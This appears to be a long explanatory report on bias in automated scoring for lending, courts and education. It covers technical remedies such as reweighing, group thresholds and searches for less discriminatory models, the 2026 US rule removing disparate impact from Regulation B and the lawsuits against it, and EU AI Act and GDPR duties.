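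Learning about refused applicants costs money too. If Dana's lender approved 50 of them at random each year and 30% defaulted, at $5,000 per default, it would lose $75,000 a year before counting the interest the others paid. A large lender might accept that loss to learn whether its refusals are right. A court cannot so easily release defendants at random to test a score, and Valdrighi and colleagues note that deciding bail by a coin flip raises ethical concerns.

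A more basic objection is that people can rely on a dashboard, a screen showing the current measures and limits, instead of judging whether the system should exist. A green light means only that a gap is below a limit somebody chose. Wisconsin's dropout scores would have looked good on a dashboard that tracked accuracy, although there was little evidence that they helped students graduate. Monitoring is also nearly useless for a system that makes all its decisions at once, as England's grading model did in 2020.

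Monitoring is still worth doing, although these are good reasons not to treat it as permission to keep using a system, because people who want to close a system need the same records as those who run it. An institution can make the dashboard less likely to replace judgement by measuring whether the system helps anyone, and by setting a date on which the system will shut down unless a senior official gives written reasons for keeping it.

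## What can be done once bias is found?

The best response to bias depends on its cause. An institution can correct the software or the data, change what the system predicts or which inputs it uses, adjust the training or the thresholds, pass cases to people, or stop using the system. Many of the best-known technical methods adjust the results without addressing the cause. They can shrink a gap with little effort, but they can also hide a problem or create a new one.

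### Correcting the data, the target or the inputs

If the bias comes from a software fault, the institution should fix the fault and then rerun old cases to find the people it scored wrongly. Better data help when records are too few or inaccurate, but no later adjustment can make up for training a model to predict the wrong outcome. A lender that trained its model on loan officers' past decisions could train it on repayment instead. A court could predict arrests for violence rather than arrests of all kinds. Arrests for violence probably reflect offending more evenly, but they are rarer, so the model would have fewer cases to learn from.

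Deleting an input from a finished formula is risky because it has the same effect as setting that input to zero for everyone. Without "years in current job", Dana's lender would score her as if she had started her job that day, and her estimated chance of default would rise from 24% to 32%. OxRec has a similar flaw because it treats everyone as free of severe mental illness.

Deleting the neighbourhood term would lower Dana's score to 17.5%, but nobody else's score would rise to compensate, so the lender would underestimate total defaults. Retraining the model without the term corrects this. If 30% of borrowers live in such neighbourhoods and neighbourhood is unrelated to the other inputs, retraining would raise the starting value by about 0.12. Dana would then score about 19%, and an applicant from another neighbourhood who had scored 19% would score about 21%, which is over the threshold.

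The main remedy US lenders described to Black and colleagues is to drop one input at a time and retrain the model. Several interviewees thought this no longer worked for complex models, presumably because the remaining inputs can supply most of the information in the dropped one.

### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing keeps every record but makes some count for more in training. The weight is the number of records one would expect if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In this example, 10% of Group A's 800 borrowers defaulted and 30% of Group B's 200, or 14% overall:

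| | Actual loans | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 720 | 688 | 0.96 |
| Group A, defaulted | 80 | 112 | 1.40 |
| Group B, repaid | 140 | 172 | 1.23 |
| Group B, defaulted | 60 | 28 | 0.47 |

With these weights, both groups default at 14%, so the model gains little from using a proxy for group. This may bring the scores closer to the truth if the original 30% came from biased records, but if Group B's borrowers actually default more often, the model will tend to underestimate their risk. Narla cites research on hiring data in which equalising the base rates seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when researchers checked against data from an audit study.

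Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested reweighing on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A disadvantaged group's approval rate rose from 67% to 85% of the reference group's rate, above the four-fifths threshold. The AUC of the logistic regression fell only from 0.734 to 0.723.

That would be a very good trade-off, but the preprint's numbers are inconsistent. It reports an original approval gap of 5.7 percentage points and a ratio of 0.67 between the groups' approval rates, which means the lender must have approved about 12% of one group and 17% of the other. Only 15.2% of applicants defaulted, so a model that refused so many people could have classified at most a third of applicants correctly, yet the preprint reports an accuracy of 78.5%. It also lists the group variable among the model's coefficients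 while stating that the model did not use it. The data are private and come from one lender, and Alcarva inferred group membership from surnames and postal areas. The result gives other lenders a reason to try reweighing, but not a reliable estimate of the trade-off.

### Building fairness into the training

A developer can also change the training objective. The training procedure can minimise the error rate plus, say, half the gap in approval rates, rather than the error rate alone. It then allows up to one percentage point more error if that narrows the gap by two points. In adversarial debiasing, the developer trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and the procedure penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct. Alcarva reports a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765 for boosted trees trained this way, though the same doubts apply.

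These methods need data on group membership during training but not when the lender scores an applicant. Many US lenders still avoid them because they fear that any use of such data in building a model counts as disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading of the law. An engineer whose firm used an adversarial method told Black and colleagues that it was far more effective than dropping inputs.

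### Separate thresholds for each group

An institution that cannot retrain a model, perhaps because a vendor owns it, can still change the thresholds. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, scores them accurately and approves anyone with a chance of default of up to 20%:

| Chance of default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 100 |
| 20% | 300 | 200 |
| 30% | 150 | 200 |
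| 40% | 100 | 200 |
| 50% | 50 | 300 |

The lender approves 70% of Group A and 30% of Group B. If it raises Group B's threshold to 40%, it will approve 70% of both groups. Of the 400 additional borrowers, about 260 will repay and 140 will default.

Narla tested threshold adjustment in eight evaluations in areas such as lending, criminal justice and education. The adjustment narrowed the approval gap, or its equivalent, in 9 of the 14 model-dataset combinations where the gap started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5 points. Narla concludes that institutions should measure the gap before deciding to adjust anything.

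The method probably works better on large gaps than this suggests. Four of the five failures came from groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, and without those groups 13 of the 14 gaps narrowed. The fifth came from a model that had nearly memorised its training records, which Narla had also used to choose the thresholds. When Narla chose them using other records, the gap almost disappeared. However, two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data. Counting those data once leaves 6 successes out of 11 or 7 out of 12, depending on which version one keeps.

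The evidence of harm near parity is weaker. The largest increase in the gap was from 0.9 to 3.1 points, in a model of farm loans that compared types of business, not people. The adjustment also raised the share of these loans predicted to default from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. A gap has more room to grow when a model flags more cases.

Adjusting a model's decision thresholds can even out how often it flags rich and poor borrowers while making it flag too many of both. On data from the US online lender Lending Club, one model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. The adjustment brought the two rates almost level, but only because the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, when the actual default rate was 20%. The software had chosen thresholds that gave equal importance to recognising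 defaulters and recognising good borrowers, although good borrowers are far more common. The ratio between the two rates would not reveal this overprediction.

### Are separate thresholds fair?

The argument for separate thresholds is strongest when the same score means different things for different groups. COMPAS overstated women's risk relative to men's in Broward County, so a single threshold held women to a stricter standard. Separate thresholds would have corrected this, though refitting the scores would have been more direct.

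In the lending example the scores are accurate, so the argument for using different cutoffs for each group needs another basis, such as making up for past exclusion from credit. The objection is also strongest here, because an applicant with a 30% chance of default would get a loan in Group B but be refused one in Group A. Critics call this the plainest form of disparate treatment, whatever the motive. The lender would also need to know every applicant's group.

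Defenders can answer that a single threshold isn't neutral if the data behind the scores reflect past discrimination. That is a good reason to help Group B, but it doesn't show that more loans would help, because a loan that ends in default harms the borrower too.

### When approval harms the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, calculated how a lender's thresholds change a group's average credit score. Suppose again that repaying a loan adds 40 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes off 80, and that a refusal changes nothing. For Group B, the results are:

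| Group B's threshold | Share approved | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | +2.8 |
| 20% | 30% | +6.0 |
| 30% | 50% | +6.8 |
| 40% | 70% | +5.2 |
| 50% | 100% | −0.8 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% helps the group, but raising it to 40%, as equal approval rates require, leaves the group worse off than under the lender's original policy. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 120 points, equal approval rates would lower the group's average score by 2.4 points, while the original policy would raise it by 4.0.

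Liu and colleagues proved that equal approval rates can improve a group's average score, leave it unchanged or reduce it. Equal approval rates among people who would repay can have the same three effects, but sometimes avoid a decline that equal approval rates overall would cause. A lender that only maximises profit will not lower the average if its break-even point is stricter than the borrowers'. The researchers suggest choosing the threshold that helps the group most, within a limit on the lender's losses. In this example, that would be 30%.

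This result depends on accurate scores. If the lender underestimates Group B's ability to repay, more generous thresholds are less likely to do harm. The model also assumes that a refusal does not harm the applicant, which is doubtful for someone who needs a first loan to build a credit record.

The outcome can differ over a longer period. In a simulation described in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), equal approval rates temporarily harmed the advantaged group, but both groups eventually ended up better off. Valdrighi and colleagues add that a policy aimed at equality may lead a lender to refuse more people in the advantaged group, in which case the lender benefits overall only if its later gains on the disadvantaged group exceed its losses on the advantaged group. None of the three studies followed actual borrowers. They show that a lender should track what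 happens to the people it newly approves, but they can't determine where it should set the threshold.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can avoid separate rules by looking for a single model for all applicants that is about as accurate as the current one and has a smaller gap in approval rates. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) defines such an alternative as a model that one can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller gap.

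Less discriminatory alternatives to a biased model often exist because training involves arbitrary choices, such as which records to train on. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but make them about different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that businesses should have to make reasonable efforts to find these alternatives.

Requiring equal approval rates limits how accurate a lending model can be, but this limit rarely matters. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 90% of one group and 80% of the other would repay. A perfect model would approve 900 and 800 people, a gap of 10 percentage points. Closing the gap would take at least 100 mistakes among the 2,000 applicants, so only a model that is more than 95% accurate must have some gap. This doesn't show that a lender could build an equally accurate model without the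 gap, because constructing one this way would require knowing who will repay.

In practice, a lender trains many models, discards the inaccurate ones, and compares the rest on data it did not use in training. When Laufer and colleagues tried this on US income data, choosing from 100 random forests cut the gap by about one percentage point and slightly improved performance. Choosing among single decision trees cut it by 4.5 points. They found no significant improvement on a small German credit dataset, where the original gap was tiny. In the random forest test on the income data, the model they chose had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time. A lender acting in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves less discriminatory.

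Finding the best model is computationally hard in general, but Laufer and colleagues show that a lender with full information could efficiently find one that comes close. A lender also needs to know when to stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the cost of another model with its expected benefit. If training and testing one more model costs $50, and the lender values each percentage-point reduction in the gap at $10,000, it should stop once it expects the next model to narrow the gap by less than 0.005 percentage points. The method calculates an upper limit on that expected improvement, which the lender could show to a court.

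In tests by Hays and colleagues on credit, employment and housing data, disparity often varied by about 20% between retrained models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one brought almost no further gain. But these models were trained on samples of 3,000 records. Large lenders have hundreds of thousands or millions, which would probably make the retrained models more alike and leave less to gain.

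Lenders differ greatly in how hard they look for fairer models. Black and colleagues heard about a few that train thousands of models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1–2% of the best. Others accept no loss of performance. One interviewee had met modellers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another interviewee asked why firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, yet refuse any loss to reduce a disparity. This inconsistency is hard to defend, and it supports the Upstart monitor's warning about demanding exactly equal accuracy.

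The way lenders organise their work also makes bias harder to fix. Many withhold data on race from the people who build the models, and some withhold the test results too. One engineer described modellers who were told that they had to change the model but not what was wrong with it.

### Passing cases to people, or stopping

A lender can send applicants near the threshold to an employee who can find out facts the model doesn't have, such as why Dana missed two payments. Software can also switch borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Alcarva reports that this raised a neural network's approval ratio from 0.58 to 0.81, but the method uses each applicant's group, so it is open to the same objection as separate thresholds.

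Withdrawing a system is the right response when too little of it is worth repairing. The Dutch student finance agency had no good evidence for two of its three criteria, so combining them more fairly would have achieved little. An institution that withdraws a system still has to decide what replaces it, and should measure the replacement for bias in the same way. When England went back to teachers' grades in 2020, students at schools that had marked strictly were at a disadvantage.

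## What does the law require, and what has changed?

Laws on automated decisions can require institutions to give reasons, avoid discrimination, test and monitor their systems, and let a person review the result. US lenders must still give reasons, but since July 2026 the main federal regulation on credit discrimination has covered only intentional discrimination. In the European Union, most duties to test and monitor scoring systems will not apply until December 2027.

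| Duty at the end of 2026 | US lending | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons | Specific main reasons for a refusal | An explanation of how an automated decision used a person's data |
| Avoid discrimination | Intentional discrimination everywhere; disparate impact for home loans and under some state laws | Direct and indirect discrimination, with coverage that varies by trait and country |
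| Test and monitor | Mostly through bank supervision and settlements | The AI Act, from December 2027 |
| Provide human review | No general federal right | For automated decisions with serious effects |

### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 and its regulation, Regulation B, give a US lender 30 days to answer a complete application. A lender that refuses must state its specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. Dana's letter would have to name something like her missed payments or her debts, although the rules leave lenders some choice in how they decide which reason comes first.

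The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, explained how this applies to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving accurate reasons. In the second circular, CFPB (2023), it said lenders could not tick a reason on its sample form if that was not the real reason. The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

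The circulars only interpreted the regulation, so withdrawing them left the duty in place. The 2026 amendments did not change it either, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A lender that cannot find out why its model refuses people is still breaking the rule, but a refused applicant can no longer point to a plain federal statement saying so.

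Other rights depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental history. If it came from a credit reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. If the lender got the same payment records from the applicant's bank account with her permission, she may not have those rights.

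In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not meet this requirement. It suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result, known as a counterfactual explanation, might be enough.

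The credit agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted much more secrecy in State v. Loomis, although that case concerned a prison sentence and this one a phone contract.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that a person made with the system's help. Since it applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect until the rest of the high-risk rules apply.

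### What the 2026 credit rule changed

From 1977, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A practice that had a disparate impact could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. Dana's lender would have had to defend its use of neighbourhood, and a model that was about as accurate without neighbourhood data would have been strong evidence against the lender.

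The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule it published in April 2026, which took effect on July 21. The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not provide for such a test. A neutral input can still count as discrimination if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected trait, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

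A scoring model will rarely violate a ban on intentional discrimination. A training procedure set the weight on Dana's neighbourhood, and the people who supplied the input may have been thinking only of accuracy. US courts generally do not treat knowing that a rule will harm a group as intending the harm, so even a lender that measured the effect on Dana's ethnic group and kept the input might not be liable.

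The rule also removes one remedy for past exclusion. Regulation B used to let for-profit lenders run special programmes with easier terms for a disadvantaged group, which could mean a separate threshold. These programmes may no longer select people by race, colour, national origin or sex. If they select by a trait that is still allowed, such as age, the lender must have evidence that each borrower would not have got the credit otherwise. Programmes based on income or area remain legal if they do not use a protected trait directly.

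### Does the Act cover disparate impact?

In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB concludes from the wording of ECOA that Congress banned only disparate treatment. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), it relied largely on that Act's language about effects, which forbids people to refuse to sell or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such language and forbids a lender to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other traits.

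Critics reply that the Fair Housing Act's clause on home loans doesn't mention effects either. Like ECOA, it simply forbids discrimination, and the Supreme Court held that it also covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that nearby provisions in the Act support that reading. One protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the law reached only deliberate discrimination. ECOA's exceptions instead permit things like asking about an applicant's marital status, which would otherwise be evidence of disparate treatment. The distinction is coherent, but it means that two very similar bans on lending discrimination have different meanings because of the text around them.

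The history of the Act favours the critics. When Congress extended it to race in 1976, a Senate report said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and cited Griggs v. Duke Power, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. Supporters of the rule object that the report came two years after Congress chose the word "discriminate". This objection is weak for race, because the 1974 Act covered only sex and marital status, and Congress reenacted the whole Act in 1976 with race added. A better objection is that Congress does not vote on committee reports.

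Critics also point out that the Act tells courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation was intentional, which seems to imply that some violations are not. The agency reads this provision as referring to degrees of intent, from recklessness to malice. Two federal appeals courts have held that the Act covers disparate impact and two more have assumed it does, but the agency says the first two did not analyse the Act's text.

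The two sides also disagree about the effects of the old test. The CFPB fears that it led lenders to consider protected traits when they designed their policies, and to avoid new methods that might have widened access to credit. Opponents complained that the agency gave no examples of lenders considering protected traits in this way. Black and colleagues' interviews suggest the opposite, since many lenders withheld data on race from the people who built their models. The fear about new methods is harder to dismiss, because nobody can count the products that lenders never launched. But if a lender cannot offer a product because its own tests show an unjustified disparity, it has learned about a problem it should know about.

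Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Many warned that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The agency replied to such objections that "policy cannot override the law", so the outcome depends on whether it has read the law correctly.

### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. Its co-plaintiffs are Rise Economy, another advocacy group, and BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test for bias and so have a commercial interest in the old rule. In its announcement, NFHA argues that the change makes harmful lending algorithms more likely. The plaintiffs also challenge how the agency made the rule, including its cost analysis, a comment period of only 32 days and the authority of its acting director.

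The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, so a ruling before then is very unlikely. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the loser to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The Supreme Court decided the 2015 housing case by five votes to four and has become more conservative since.

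The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Two suits in different parts of the country could produce conflicting rulings, which would make the Supreme Court more likely to take up the question.

Applicants can also sue. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency in charge, so a judge could still allow a disparate impact claim under ECOA. But ECOA gives a defence to lenders that act in good faith in conformity with an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Courts would have to decide whether using a model that harms one group counts as acting "in conformity with" a regulation that merely stopped forbidding it.

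### What still applies

The CFPB was carrying out an executive order of April 2025 that told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. The order also told the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many lenders that are not banks, to review its pending cases that relied on disparate impact. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for it. Black and colleagues found that lenders audited their models mainly because examiners checked, so this change to examinations may matter as much as the rule itself.

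In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations it funds, which include many police forces and courts. Individuals had been unable to sue under those rules since 2001, so they mainly lost federal enforcement.

Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act over home loans, including loans to improve a home or loans secured on one. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but that would not overturn the Supreme Court decision allowing these claims. Unlike ECOA, the Fair Housing Act does not cover age, marital status or income from public assistance. If a mortgage model unintentionally harmed older applicants, they would have to rely on state law or persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong about ECOA.

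State law is also the main recourse for credit cards, car loans, student loans and personal loans like Dana's. Every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, but only some cover disparate impact. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of the state's law on the day the CFPB published the rule. Massachusetts did not need the federal rule for its case against Earnest. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying that civil rights protections in lending, education and other fields remain enforceable, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

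Greenberg Traurig advises lenders that work in several states to keep monitoring for disparate impact. A national lender that uses one model everywhere has to comply with the strictest state's law. A lender that operates only in a state with a weaker law, or one willing to maintain several models, has less reason to do this monitoring.

### Testing and monitoring in the United States

No general federal statute requires US lenders to test their models for bias, whereas the federal prison score PATTERN is checked every year. Some industry groups supported the 2026 rule but asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could estimate applicants' race to test their own lending, because state law and the Fair Housing Act would still apply.

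Bank regulators expect banks to check their models for errors. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC called for validation by people who did not build the model, regular comparison of predictions with outcomes, and continued monitoring. The OCC told small banks in October 2025 that they could scale this work to their size and did not have to validate every model each year. The guidance is about losses a bad model could cause the bank, so a model that predicts defaults well can pass such a review despite a large gap between groups. But according to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve was still warning in November 2026 that rental and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices.

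Since 1996, ECOA has let lenders keep some of their own tests confidential, to encourage them to look for problems. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending out paired applicants, but not statistical analysis of existing loan files. That analysis is more useful for checking a model like the one Dana's lender uses, but ECOA gives lenders less incentive to do it.

Colorado has gone further than other states. The AI law it passed in 2024 required institutions to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by automated systems in lending, education and several other fields, and it counted unlawful disparate impact as discrimination. It also required them to assess each system every year, give reasons for unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data. The legislature has since reopened the law, so the 2024 text shows the state's approach rather than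 a lender's current duties. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has now adopted rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection. The rules can therefore apply after a loan is made, for example when a program decides whom to pursue for late payments.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU chose to regulate by use. Its AI Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, and most of the systems described so far resemble something on the list:

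| Field | High-risk | Outside the category, or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Detecting financial fraud; scoring companies |
| Education | Deciding admission, marking work, choosing a level of education, watching for cheating in tests | Offering tutoring to likely dropouts; checking homework for AI-written text |
| Justice | Estimating the risk of reoffending; helping judges research or apply the law | Purely administrative work |

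Since February 2025 the Act has also banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on facts linked to criminal activity. The Dutch probation services describe OxRec as such a tool.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both. The provider must examine its training data for bias and make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will score. OxRec's Swedish data would be hard to defend under that rule. Under strict conditions, the provider may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. This permission addresses an obstacle the auditors of the Dutch student finance agency faced.

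A high-risk system must record events automatically, and the deployer must keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a complaint but much too short to check a two-year prediction. After launch, the provider must carry out post-market monitoring, which means following a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

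Public bodies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and so must institutions that score people's creditworthiness. But for most of the uses in the table, the provider certifies its own compliance. An outside authority may look at the evidence only after something has gone wrong.

These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses in the table. Providers had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. People scored by these systems will wait 16 months longer for the protection, though existing laws on data protection and discrimination still apply.

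### Why OxRec's duties start in 2030

The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security gives a later compliance date for OxRec, August 2030, because the tool was already in use. The Act normally applies to an existing system only if its design changes significantly after the new rules take effect. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they haven't changed.

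If the probation services bring OxRec back before December 2027, they could still have until 2030 to comply. If they refit all its weights after December 2027, that would probably count as a significant change, and the duties would apply sooner. The transition rule thus gives an agency a reason not to change a flawed design.

Private lenders have no final deadline for the models they already use. Many retrain their models every year, and it is unclear how much a model has to change before retraining counts as a significant change of design.

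### Is a weighted sum AI?

All of this assumes that OxRec is an AI system. The AI Act defines one as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The Dutch student finance agency used a score based on such rules, so the Act might not have covered it.

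OxRec and the model used by Dana's lender fall in between. Each is a short formula that a clerk could work out by hand, but a statistical procedure chose the weights from data. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission excluded some systems from the definition because they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it mentioned linear and logistic regression in that context. On one reading, this exempts any score that comes from a regression. On a narrower reading, it exempts only software that speeds up established calculations, and a regression that learns from past borrowers to judge new ones is still covered.

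The narrower reading fits the Act better. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, so it would be strange to exempt logistic regression, which lenders have long used and which is one of the most common scoring methods. The broad reading also has some merit, because simple formulas are easier to check and lighter rules might encourage lenders to choose them. But OxRec was simple too, and nobody checked its software. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the EU Court of Justice will ultimately decide.

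### When a person has to be able to step in

The GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented. An institution relying on either of these exceptions must still let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

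In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Credit agencies had argued that the rules on automated decisions did not apply to them, because they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. In this case, a bank had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after getting her score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. SCHUFA told her in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the details secret. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would owe her no explanation and the bank would not have one to give.

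The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. In the German case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The outcome might be different if a bank's employees overrode the score in half of all cases. Override rates, which a lender should be recording anyway, could become evidence of whether people really made the decisions. The ruling makes it harder for an institution to escape the law by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

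The AI Act will also require reviewers of high-risk systems to have the competence, training and authority to do the job. They must understand the system's limits, know about automation bias, and be able to disregard a result or stop the system. These conditions are sensible but may not be enough, because a discriminatory model influenced the bankers and recruiters in the European Commission's own experiment despite a warning.

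US federal law does not give rejected loan applicants a general right to have a person review their application. Colorado's 2024 law promised an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, California's privacy agency adopted rules that will let people opt out of some automated decisions about loans or education, starting in January 2027. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with authority to change the result. But the state's privacy law exempts much of the data already covered by federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws, so the rules will do little for many loan applicants. In criminal cases a judge always makes the decision, but no one checks how much weight the judge gave the score, even in Wisconsin after Loomis.
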